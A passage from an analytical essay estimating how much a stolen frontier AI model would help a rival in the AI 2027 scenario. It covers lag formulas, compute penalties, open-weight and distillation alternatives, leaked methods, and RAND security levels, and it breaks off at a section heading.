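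To apply the formula to a theft, suppose the leader's best model lets its researchers produce four times as much code as they would without AI, and the follower's own models let its researchers produce three times as much. With the stolen model, the follower's researchers could produce a third more code than they do now. If coding takes 35 percent of their time, their research would speed up by about 11 percent. With a *b* of 0.5, the follower could get the same gain from 22 percent more chips.

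If the follower's own models were useless for coding, the theft would speed up its research by 62 percent, as much as having 2.6 times as many chips would. That would give it far more reason to steal. But Chinese companies already have capable models, so the smaller gain is the better estimate for them, unless the leader is keeping a much stronger model to itself.

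## How the lag changes after a theft

A theft shortens the follower's calendar lag once. After that, the lag grows again if the follower's research is slower than the leader's was at the same level, regardless of the leader's speed today.

### A rule for the lag

Suppose a follower is two months behind. If it works as fast as the leader did two months ago, it does in one month what the leader did in the corresponding month, and stays two months behind. If it works at 70 percent of that speed, it falls another 0.3 months behind. The lag therefore grows each month by 1 minus the ratio of the two speeds:

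growth of the lag per month = 1 − *v<sub>F</sub>*(now) / *v<sub>L</sub>*(then)

Here *v<sub>F</sub>* is the follower's research speed, *v<sub>L</sub>* is the leader's, and "then" is the moment when the leader had made as much progress as the follower has now. If *P* is a project's total progress and *D* is the lag, then by definition *P<sub>F</sub>*(*t*) = *P<sub>L</sub>*(*t* − *D*). Differentiating both sides gives *v<sub>F</sub>*(*t*) = *v<sub>L</sub>*(*t* − *D*) × (1 − d*D*/d*t*), which rearranges to the formula above.

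At the same level, both projects have equally good AI, so only compute separates their speeds. If the follower has a fraction *k* of the leader's compute, the ratio of speeds is *k<sup>b</sup>*, where *b* measures how strongly research speed depends on compute. After *t* months, the lag is:

lag = starting lag + *t* × (1 − *k<sup>b</sup>*)

The AI R&D progress multiplier does not affect how fast the lag changes. A follower with half the compute and a *b* of 0.5 falls another 0.29 months behind every month, whether AI is speeding up research threefold or fiftyfold. In effect, it repeats the leader's history at 71 percent of the original speed.

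The starting lag depends mostly on how long the stolen model takes to install. The copy is up to date at the moment of the theft, but the leader keeps working while the follower gets it to run. If installation takes a month and the follower makes no other progress in that time, it starts one month behind. Six months later, with half the leader's compute, the follower is 2.8 months behind if *b* is 0.5 and 4 months behind if *b* is 1.

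The next table shows the lag on a fixed day, changing one assumption at a time. In the base case, the follower got the stolen model running six months before that day, when it was one month behind the leader, and has half the leader's compute throughout. The figures are illustrative calculations from the formula, not published forecasts.

| Change to the base case | Lag in months if *b* = 0.5 | If *b* = 1 |
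|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Follower has three quarters of the leader's compute | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Follower has a third | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Follower has a tenth | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Starting lag of two weeks | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Starting lag of three months | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Theft three months earlier | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Theft three months later | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Second theft three months after the first | 1.9 | 2.5 |
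| No theft, starting lag of six months | 7.8 | 9.0 |

The theft cuts the follower's lag from six months to one, but the follower then loses ground at the same rate as it would have without the theft. It therefore stays five months closer to the leader than it would otherwise have been. Its lag still grows back to six months, after 17 months if *b* is 0.5 and after 10 months if *b* is 1.

A second theft leaves the follower where a single theft on the later date would have, and it gains the follower less time than the first did. If *b* is 0.5, the lag has grown back to 1.9 months just before the second copy is running. If that copy also takes a month to install, the second theft gains the follower only about four weeks, compared with five months for the first. Installing the second copy should be quicker, because the follower already has the software to run such a model. If it takes two weeks,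 the gain rises to about six weeks. Stealing a model helps only if the follower can install it in less time than its current lag.

### Why the lag eventually stops growing

The table assumes the follower has the same fraction of the leader's compute at every stage. But the rule compares the follower's current speed with the leader's speed at an earlier date, when the leader had fewer chips than it has now.

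Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, the company had 82 percent as much compute two months ago as it has today. A follower with half of the leader's current compute therefore has 61 percent of what the leader had two months ago, which makes the compute penalty smaller than a 50 percent ratio would. If the follower's compute grows at the same rate, the lag after six months is 2.4 months rather than 2.8 when *b* is 0.5, and 3.2 months rather than 4 when *b* is 1.

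The penalty keeps shrinking as the lag grows. Once the follower is 6.8 months behind, it has as many chips as the leader had at the same level and can work just as fast. The lag then stops growing, whatever the value of *b*. In general, the lag settles at the time it takes the leader's compute to grow by a factor of 1/*k*, which is almost 11 months for a follower with a third of the leader's compute.

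This may explain why DeepCent stays about six months behind from mid-2026 until the theft, rather than losing ground steadily. The theft cuts the lag well below what DeepCent's chip supply would normally produce. The lag then grows back, but slowly compared with the events of 2027. With half the compute, it takes about 16 months to grow from one month to four if *b* is 0.5, and about 9 months if *b* is 1. If the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes the two years that Lifland now expects, the thief is five to six months behind by the end.

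The lag levels off only if the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's. Tighter export controls would reduce *k*, and the lag would level off at a higher value.

### The lags implied by the scenario's multipliers

The multipliers in Dean's table of both companies give a separate estimate of the lag, measured as the time since OpenBrain had DeepCent's current multiplier. In December 2026, DeepCent's multiplier is 1.5. OpenBrain's rose from 1.3 to 2 over the preceding year and, if it grew by the same percentage each month, passed 1.5 in April 2026. DeepCent is therefore eight months behind.

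Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume steady percentage growth when they fill in multipliers between milestones. This comparison of the companies treats a multiplier as a measure of the AI's quality, as their formal definition does.

The last column converts each lag into a progress gap, the number of months humans without AI would need to do the research that separates the two companies. The gap is OpenBrain's multiplier summed over the lag. If the multiplier grows exponentially at a rate *g* per month, the gap is the difference between the two companies' multipliers divided by *g*. From June to August 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so *g* is 0.458 and the gap is 15 / 0.458, or about 33 months.

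| Date | DeepCent's multiplier | When OpenBrain had it | Calendar lag | Progress gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 1.5 | April 2026 | 8 months | 14 months |
| April 2027 | 4 | March 2027 | 1 month | 4.4 months |
| August 2027 | 10 | June 2027 | 2 months | 33 months |
| December 2027 | 200 | October 2027 | 1.7 months | 870 months |

These lags and gaps are calculated from the multipliers and were not published with the scenario. The August row uses the multiplier of 10 that *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain in June. Dean's table alone would give a lag of 2.3 months and a gap of 37. The December 2026 lag is the least certain, because multipliers near 1 change slowly. If only the part of the multiplier above 1 is assumed to grow steadily, the lag is seven months, while Dean puts it at about six.

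The method used to calculate the progress gaps also implies that OpenBrain does about 52 months' worth of human research between March and August 2027, while it advances from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate for the same step, with humans working alone, is about four years. The closeness of the two figures gives some support to the calculated gaps.

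Between December 2026 and August 2027, DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain falls from eight months to two, but its progress gap more than doubles. The lag shrinks because DeepCent stole a recent model. The gap grows because OpenBrain by then does as much research in two months as it used to do in more than a year.

The theft still narrows the gap, which would have been about 55 months rather than 33 if DeepCent had stayed six months behind until August. It cuts the lag by two thirds but the gap by only two fifths. The gap shrinks less because, when research is accelerating, the leader makes most of its progress in the latest months, and the thief still lacks that progress.

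The lag is the more useful measure for OpenBrain's decision about a pause. If OpenBrain paused while two months ahead, DeepCent, with half the compute, would need 2.8 months to catch up at *b* = 0.5 and 4 months at *b* = 1.

### Whether the scenario's numbers are consistent

DeepCent's multiplier is 10 in August, the same as OpenBrain's two months earlier. If that figure describes what DeepCent achieves on its own chips, it includes no penalty for scarce compute. Under the formal definition, the penalty should instead appear in how the lag changes over time.

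In the story, DeepCent's implied lag behind OpenBrain grows from about one month in April to two in August. DeepCent is therefore moving at 74 percent of the speed OpenBrain had at the same level, which with half the compute implies a *b* of 0.43. The lag is still two months in September and October, then reaches three in November. The growth from August to November implies a *b* of about 0.6. These values are rough because the stated lags are rounded to whole months, but they are close to the AI Futures Model's suggested range of 0.5 to 0.65.

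The claim that DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace in August fits less well. OpenBrain's multiplier in June was only 40 percent of its August value, so half the August pace is 1.25 times the June pace. At that speed, DeepCent's lag would shrink by a quarter of a month every month, yet *AI 2027* predicts that it will grow.

Leaked secrets could account for some of the extra speed, since China keeps a spy in OpenBrain until August. DeepCent has less work to do at each level if it gets some of OpenBrain's advances from leaks. If DeepCent has half the compute and *b* is 0.5, leaks would have to supply 29 percent of the advances to keep the lag constant, and 43 percent to make DeepCent 1.25 times as fast as OpenBrain was in June.

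The first share is conceivable, but the second is harder to believe. Dean estimates that 20 of the 2,000 OpenBrain employees with access to secrets are leaking them to China in December 2026, but only three the following April and one that August, while the number of new methods to report rises enormously.

China's decision to pool its compute also helps DeepCent, but not enough to stop the lag from growing. By August, DeepCent has about 6 million H100-equivalents. Dean gives the leading company an average of 9 million in the second quarter, so DeepCent has about two thirds of what OpenBrain had in June. With a *b* of 0.5, DeepCent would work at 82 percent of OpenBrain's June speed, and the lag would grow by less than a week per month. To work at 1.25 times OpenBrain's June speed, it would need about 14 million H100-equivalents.

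A third possibility is that "half the pace" refers to something other than algorithmic research on the same day. Including progress from growing compute does little to explain the phrase, because by the half-and-half rule DeepCent would move at 42 percent of OpenBrain's pace even without a compute penalty.

The figure fits the story best if it means half the speed that OpenBrain had at the same level, although the scenario does not state this explicitly. When *b* is 1, having half the compute halves the speed, and the scenario attributes the slower pace mainly to a shortage of compute. On this reading, the lag would grow from two months in August to three and a half in November, close to the stated three.

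DeepCent's multiplier of 200 in December is too high under any such reading. Starting from a two-month lag in August, a follower with half the compute and a *b* of 0.5 would be 3.2 months behind by December. OpenBrain's multiplier was about 50 at the point 3.2 months earlier, so DeepCent's should be about the same in December. A multiplier of 200 puts it less than two months behind. For the lag to shrink, DeepCent must have advanced faster than OpenBrain did from the same level, with fewer chips and after losing its last spy.

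Dean also expects OpenBrain's cyberattacks to slow DeepCent, by 10 percent in August and 40 percent in December. He polled ten participants at a security workshop in January 2025. To gain an extra month of lead within three months through sabotage, they estimated, the United States would need an AI that could handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as China's could. OpenBrain's advantage by that measure is fourfold in August and fiftyfold in December. A 40 percent slowdown on top of the compute penalty would make the lag grow by almost 0.6 months each month.

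The discrepancy does not depend on the exact multiplier chosen for OpenBrain. The scenario's milestones give OpenBrain a multiplier of 250 in November, and Dean's compute forecast gives an average of 2,000 for the last quarter. These figures imply that DeepCent lags by between 1.3 and 2.1 months in December.

The likely reason is that the numbers do not come from a single model. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors made the compute forecast early and used it in the story. They wrote the timing and takeoff forecasts later, mainly to explain their reasoning, and changed little in the story because changing its pace would have taken a lot of work. Lifland describes China as "a few months behind" when the committee votes. The story's lags of two and three months are therefore better evidence of what the authors expected than the multiplier of 200 is.

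### How diminishing returns help the follower

Kokotajlo and Lifland deliberately leave the growing difficulty of research out of the multiplier. This difficulty also cancels out of the rule for the lag, as long as both projects meet the same problems in the same order, because a hard problem that slows the follower also slowed the leader.

Diminishing returns do change how much better the leader's AI is at a given lag. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need for each step in the scenario if they had no help from AI and no extra compute:

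| Step | Median time for humans alone | Multiplier at the start of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance that no further work is needed | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 |

Suppose the leader is starting the second step and the follower the first. The leader's multiplier is five times as high, but its step takes almost five times as much research. At their initial speeds, the leader would complete 1.3 steps a year and the follower 1.25, before any compute penalty. With half the compute and a *b* of 0.5, the follower would complete 0.9. So the leader is pulling away much more slowly than it would if both steps took the same amount of research. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, which lets the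 multiplier rise during each step, the median time for both steps is about 0.3 years.

The progress gap of 870 months in December 2027 equals 72 years of human research. By the same estimates, the last step alone, from the best AI researcher to a system that surpasses people at everything, takes 95 years. The gap in ability is still large, because that single step covers so much, but it has not grown 26-fold since August.

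How quickly returns diminish depends on *r*, Kokotajlo and Lifland's term for the number of times the value of AI labour doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each improvement comes faster than the last, so a follower that stays the same amount of time behind falls further behind in ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate of *r* is about 4. They report that Tom Davidson, who published a model of AI takeoff in 2023, estimated it at 2 in 2022 and later lowered his estimate to 1.2.

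If *r* is below 1, progress slows down. If *r* is 0.5 and compute is no obstacle, the AI's ability grows in proportion to time. After two years, a follower two months behind would have AI about 92 percent as able as the leader's, and the percentage gap would keep shrinking. If both projects reach a hard limit, the leader stops improving and even a badly equipped thief catches up. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such limits to lie far above human ability, because the differences they see among researchers show no sign of levelling off near the top.

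### The cost of training the next model

A project must also train a new model to put its discoveries to use, and the rule for the lag does not count this training separately. Dean estimates that OpenBrain uses 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train Agent-2 between April 2026 and March 2027, another 1 × 10<sup>28</sup> for Agent-3 by August, and another 1 × 10<sup>28</sup> for Agent-4 by December. By stealing Agent-2, DeepCent avoids the largest of these three rounds of training, but it has to use its own compute for any further training.

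OpenBrain spends about 24 percent of its compute on training Agent-3 over five months. If DeepCent had half as much compute, used the same share of it and needed the same amount of training, it would take ten months. If it started in April, a month after OpenBrain, it would finish in February 2028, six months after OpenBrain. DeepCent could finish in five months by using 48 percent of its compute, but it would then have much less for the experiments that produce better methods.

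Training time is inversely proportional to compute, so *b* is 1 for this part of the work. Better algorithms can reduce the number of operations training needs, and leaked methods would help DeepCent make that reduction. Extra AI researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments by planning each one more carefully, but they cannot do the training calculations in place of chips.

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast, training compute stays fixed and AI reaches superintelligence through better software alone. If better software is enough, a follower can keep improving its stolen model without matching the leader's training runs. Otherwise, the lag should grow at close to the rate for a *b* of 1, especially after August 2027, when DeepCent has to train its own models without a spy in OpenBrain.

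## Open models, distillation and leaked methods as substitutes for theft

A follower that steals nothing can still use its own models, download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights), or train a model on an American model's answers. It may also learn some of the leader's methods from leaks. A theft adds only the difference between the stolen model and the best model the follower could otherwise have used.

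Suppose the stolen model gives a multiplier of 3. If the best alternative gives 1.5, the theft doubles the follower's research speed. If the alternative gives 2.5, the theft adds 20 percent. With a *b* of 0.5, doubling the speed is equivalent to having four times as many chips, as it was for DeepCent and Agent-2, while a 20 percent gain is equivalent to having 44 percent more. A chip shortage doesn't change these percentages as long as the two models need about the same compute to run, because the follower would run either one on the same chips.

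How good the alternative is depends on how far it lags and how fast AI is improving. A model four months behind gives a multiplier of 1.5 if the leader's multiplier doubles every four months, but 2.5 if it doubles every 15 months. Theft is therefore much more valuable, for the same lag, when progress is fast.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it compared the best open model available with earlier closed models to find the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

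This test is lenient, because Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores at random and counted an open model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher, the lag would be six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which is higher than GPT-5 (150), released eight months earlier, but lower than Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier.

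*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports a shorter lag, based on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it matched a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Lags measured on release day therefore make open models look closer than they are on average. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

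Open models are further behind in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

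The longer lag comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. Losing track of long tasks may matter more to a thief who wants a model to do AI research, since research also consists of long tasks.

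Later tests give similar or longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored about where closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of IKEA furniture being assembled. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that, across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months before.

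The lag may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested in November that it could reach nine months, because American companies had made their models harder to copy and the US government had restricted chip rentals. But this is a projection, and Raschka's three-month figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is more recent.

### What the measured lag leaves out

These comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but a thief can take an unreleased one. If open models are four months behind the best public model, and the company has had a better one in-house for three months, stealing that model moves the follower forward seven months. Both Epoch AI and Raschka warn that unreleased models may make the true lag longer.

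Public benchmarks may also overstate the ability of open models. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. AI research resembles a private benchmark because nobody can train on the answers.

The lag also changes over time, which an average doesn't show. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes cycles in which a leading company finds a new way to improve its models and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. A theft is worth most just after such a jump, before others catch up. AISI says its result for GLM-5.2 doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

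The lower cost of running an open model partly offsets these advantages of a stolen one. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's separate hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Prices include profit margins, so the difference in the chips needed is probably smaller. Even so, a follower with few chips could run many more copies of an open model like V4 Pro than of a large stolen model. It might use the open model for routine coding and save the stolen one for harder decisions.

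### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer typically works in four steps:

1. It collects questions and tasks in the areas where its model is weak, such as mathematics or programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning that the teacher shows.
3. It discards bad answers, for instance by checking whether the code runs.
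4. It trains the student to produce the remaining answers.

Companies distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In its stricter sense, distillation requires the probabilities that the teacher model gives to every possible next token. A customer usually sees only the finished text, which contains much less information.

The teacher model runs on its owner's chips, so the student model's developer pays for answers instead of using its own compute to generate them, but it still needs compute to train the student. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that distillation might reduce the compute needed to build a model several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but it also used other improvements, so distillation can account for only part of the saving.

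Distillation doesn't require very much text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into another model, and Epoch AI thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

### What is documented and what is disputed

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and had found related activity across more than 15,000 users. It attributed a central group of those users to people linked to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

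The American government went further in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They claimed that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies also describe a grey market of proxy services, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from.

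There is good evidence that Chinese developers train AI models on the output of American ones. Reuters found the practice in both universities and industry after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents, as reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In talks with American officials, Chinese regulators defended the practice as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against cases that amounted to intellectual property theft.

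How much distillation contributes to any particular model is far less certain. Anonymous sources told The Information, a technology news site, that Kimi K3.1 Pro and a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash relied heavily on output from GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK points out that no one has published server logs or training data to confirm this, and that similar answers from two models don't prove that one was trained on the other's output.

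Anthropic says its new defences cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation were the core of Chinese development, Chinese models should fall further behind over the following months. This is only a partial test, because the US government tightened its chip controls at about the same time, and either change could explain a growing lag. Chinese developers may also have switched to OpenAI's models, as IBTimes UK's sources claim.

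The measured lag of open models already reflects whatever their developers gained from distillation, so adding a separate gain from distillation to the best open model would count it twice. But if American companies largely blocked distillation, open models would probably improve more slowly, and stealing weights would become more valuable.

### What distillation passes on less well than weights

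A stolen copy can do everything the original can. A student learns only what shows in the answers it has seen, and a small student cannot retain all of that. Epoch AI gives these scores for R1 and for smaller models distilled from it:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
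| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on the easier mathematics test but loses almost two thirds of it on the harder one. On the science test, where guessing would score 25 percent, it loses most of R1's advantage over guessing. A developer that tested its distilled model only on easy problems would overestimate how much of R1's ability it had copied.

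Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted and worse on other tasks. OpenAI's "mini" models, for instance, often recall facts less well than its larger models. Learning to reason in many kinds of situations usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, so a follower still needs the chips and software to run it.

Distillation should give a follower much of the leader's coding ability but less of its judgement about AI research. A correct function is easy to demonstrate in an answer and easy to check. Research taste is much harder to copy, because it can take weeks to find out whether an experiment was well chosen. Stealing the weights would give the follower whatever judgement the model has.

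Distillation can start only once the teacher model is available. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for internal use, so DeepCent could not distil it without first breaking in. A thief with the weights could distil the stolen model as much as its chips allowed, using the model's full output probabilities and with no risk of having its accounts banned. This would be a good way to turn a model that needs too much compute to run in large numbers into one that needs less.

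A follower could also use proxy accounts to have the leader's public models do its research directly. This would give it the use of the leader's chips, which stealing the weights would not. But the leader could read the requests and close the accounts, so the follower would be unwise to rely on this for secret work.

### Leaked methods compared with stolen weights

Model weights take up far more space than written descriptions of methods. To decide what counts as good security, Dean compares the theft of 2 terabytes of weights a month with the theft of 1 kilobyte of algorithmic secrets. That kilobyte, about 170 words of English, is a tenth of the most useful 10 kilobytes a company has produced that month. Dean writes that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth, but his figures give a ratio of two billion. He thinks around 1,000 employees of a leading company could probably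 reproduce such secrets from memory, which makes leaks very hard to prevent.

A follower gains nothing from a leaked method until it uses the method in training. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes about three months, during which the leader moves further ahead. DeepCent, by contrast, needs about a month to get the stolen Agent-2 running well. But once the follower has learned a method, it can use it in its experiments and in every later model.

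Leaked methods and stolen weights can be worth similar amounts of compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, gaining six months of methods is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as many chips. That is less than the fourfold gain from stealing a 3x model when the best alternative gives 1.5x, but more than the 1.44-fold gain when the alternative gives 2.5x. So when good open models are available, a spy who reports methods may help a follower more than a copy of the weights would. Aschenbrenner's estimate of the value of methods is far higher, but he assumes that followers would otherwise miss several years of them.

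Recent experience suggests that they would find many of them much sooner. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1, one of these models, took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Knowing that an approach works can help almost as much as knowing the details, because a company can then put all its effort into repeating it.

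A leak helps a follower only by saving it time. A follower that would have worked out a method in seven months but learns it after one gains six months of use. Methods that the leader never reveals, even through a released model, would stay useful to a thief for longer.

Copying still doesn't remove the need for compute. MiniMax and another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't just adopt what others have found. Epoch AI adds that large companies learn from small ones too, especially from those that publish their models and methods. It therefore doubts that copying could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

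### How quickly a stolen model ages

In *AI 2027*, a stolen model quickly falls behind the leader's newest one. When China steals Agent-2, the model gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 3. If it never improved its copy, DeepCent would have 75 percent of OpenBrain's multiplier in March, 30 percent in June and 12 percent in August, before counting any penalty for scarce compute.

The copy would still speed up DeepCent's research as much as on the first day, but it would lose its advantage over the alternatives. From July, when OpenBrain's American competitors release models nearly as good as Agent-2, DeepCent could distil those, and open models might follow a few months later. The unimproved copy would have been clearly better than anything else available to DeepCent for about half a year.

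The next table shows the estimated total value of such a copy of a 3x model, assuming the alternative improves steadily until it also gives 3x. Values are in months of research at the pace of the follower's staff working without AI.

| Case | Alternative starts at 1.5x | Alternative starts at 2.5x |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative catches up in 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| The same, but the copy takes a month to install | 1.7 months | 0.6 months |
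| Alternative catches up in 7 months, copy works at once | 5.3 months | 1.8 months |

If research runs at three times the pace of human staff, gaining three months of human-paced work puts the follower one month ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and gaining one month of such work puts it ten days ahead. Installing the stolen copy a month late removes over 40 percent of the gain, because the copy's lead over the alternative is largest at the start.

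These gains are much smaller than in the earlier calculation, where a theft permanently cut the follower's lag by five months. That calculation assumed that the follower could continue from the stolen model as the leader had, and so skip five months of the leader's work. A follower that only uses the model gets extra labour for a few months but still has to discover the methods for the next model. DeepCent is well placed to continue from the stolen model because it also knows many of OpenBrain's methods. A thief with only the weights would have to work out much more for itself, so its gain would probably be closer to those in the table.

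## Whether a theft succeeds, is repeated and is answered

The gains calculated so far assume that China gets the weights, gets them only once, and faces little response. In *AI 2027*, the theft succeeds because OpenBrain's security is too weak to stop a state. It happens only once because OpenBrain notices immediately and restricts the flow of data out of its datacentres. The United States also responds with export controls and sabotage, which take longer to have an effect.

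### Who each security level keeps out

RAND defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a system can probably stop. About 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry helped develop them.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget | Attacker's time and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
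| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | Up to $1 million | Several months, about 10 people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million | A year, about 100 people |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Several years, about 1,000 people |

RAND sets a weaker standard for its top level, SL5, than for the others. An SL4 system "can likely" stop its attackers, but for an SL5 system RAND asks only that someone could plausibly claim it would. In 2024 RAND thought no company could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

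Dean splits each level in two, one for weights and one for algorithmic secrets. To reach a given level for weights, a company must have a 95 percent chance of preventing the corresponding attacker from stealing a frontier model in under two months. It can therefore reach the level by making a theft slow rather than impossible. For secrets, it must keep the attacker from learning more than a tenth of the month's most useful findings. Dean's forecast for OpenBrain is as follows:

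| Date | Level for weights | Level for secrets | Size of the frontier model's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 2 terabytes |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 4 terabytes |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 8 terabytes |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 10 terabytes |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 8 terabytes |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 5 terabytes |

When China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, OpenBrain's weights are protected at security level 3, which should stop criminals and disgruntled employees but not a state. If the forecast of security levels is right, the theft's success is unsurprising. OpenBrain would have needed level 5 to be reasonably safe, and Dean expects moving from level 3 to level 5 to take about 12 months, even with the government treating it as a top priority.

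Dean expects OpenBrain to protect its secrets by cutting the number of employees with broad access to recent findings from 2,000 at the end of 2026 to 300 by April 2027 and 100 by December, which is possible only because AI is taking over the research. Even with these cuts, OpenBrain doesn't reach the top level of protection for secrets until 2028 in his text, though his table gives December 2027.

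A company may choose to protect its weights and its methods unequally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that aims for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its methods, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. This could be a mistake if the attacker wants to do AI research, because leaked methods also make stolen weights more valuable.

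### What security specialists expected

Dean based parts of the forecast on anonymous polls at two workshops on AI security. At the first, held in Berkeley in November 2024, 27 of the 30 participants answered these questions:

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No AI company will achieve SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help | 17 | 5 | 5 |
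| If AI security became the government's top defence priority, with a budget of over $100 billion, a whole frontier project could reach SL5 in under six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

The answers to the first question are lopsided enough to be informative, but only 27 people were polled. If they had been a random sample of security specialists, the share of all specialists who agree could be anywhere from about 59 to 89 percent. Fifteen of the 27 doubted that six months would be enough. The same calculation gives a range of 37 to 72 percent for that view, so we can't conclude from the poll that most specialists share it. The sample was also not random. People who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about it more than their colleagues do, though they may also know more about the defences.

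The questions are also open to interpretation. "A state" could mean a country other than China, and the stolen frontier model might not be able to speed up research. People who expected a theft in 2025 and people who expected one in 2029 would both have agreed with the first statement, although the two thefts would affect a lead very differently.

The second workshop, in January 2025, had only ten participants. They gave a 47 percent chance that, if a state stole frontier weights in 2027, the US government would learn of the theft within a month. They gave a 33 percent chance that the government would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months if it found out that China had stolen a model with expert hacking skills. They also gave a 41.5 percent chance that OpenAI's Stargate datacentre, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028.

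Dean adjusted some of these figures to fit a scenario with fast progress and a worried government. He assumes that the government finds out within a month, and he raises the last estimate enough to put OpenBrain at level 5 by the end of 2027. The forecast levels therefore come partly from the participants' views and partly from the story's other assumptions.

### Why China steals only Agent-2

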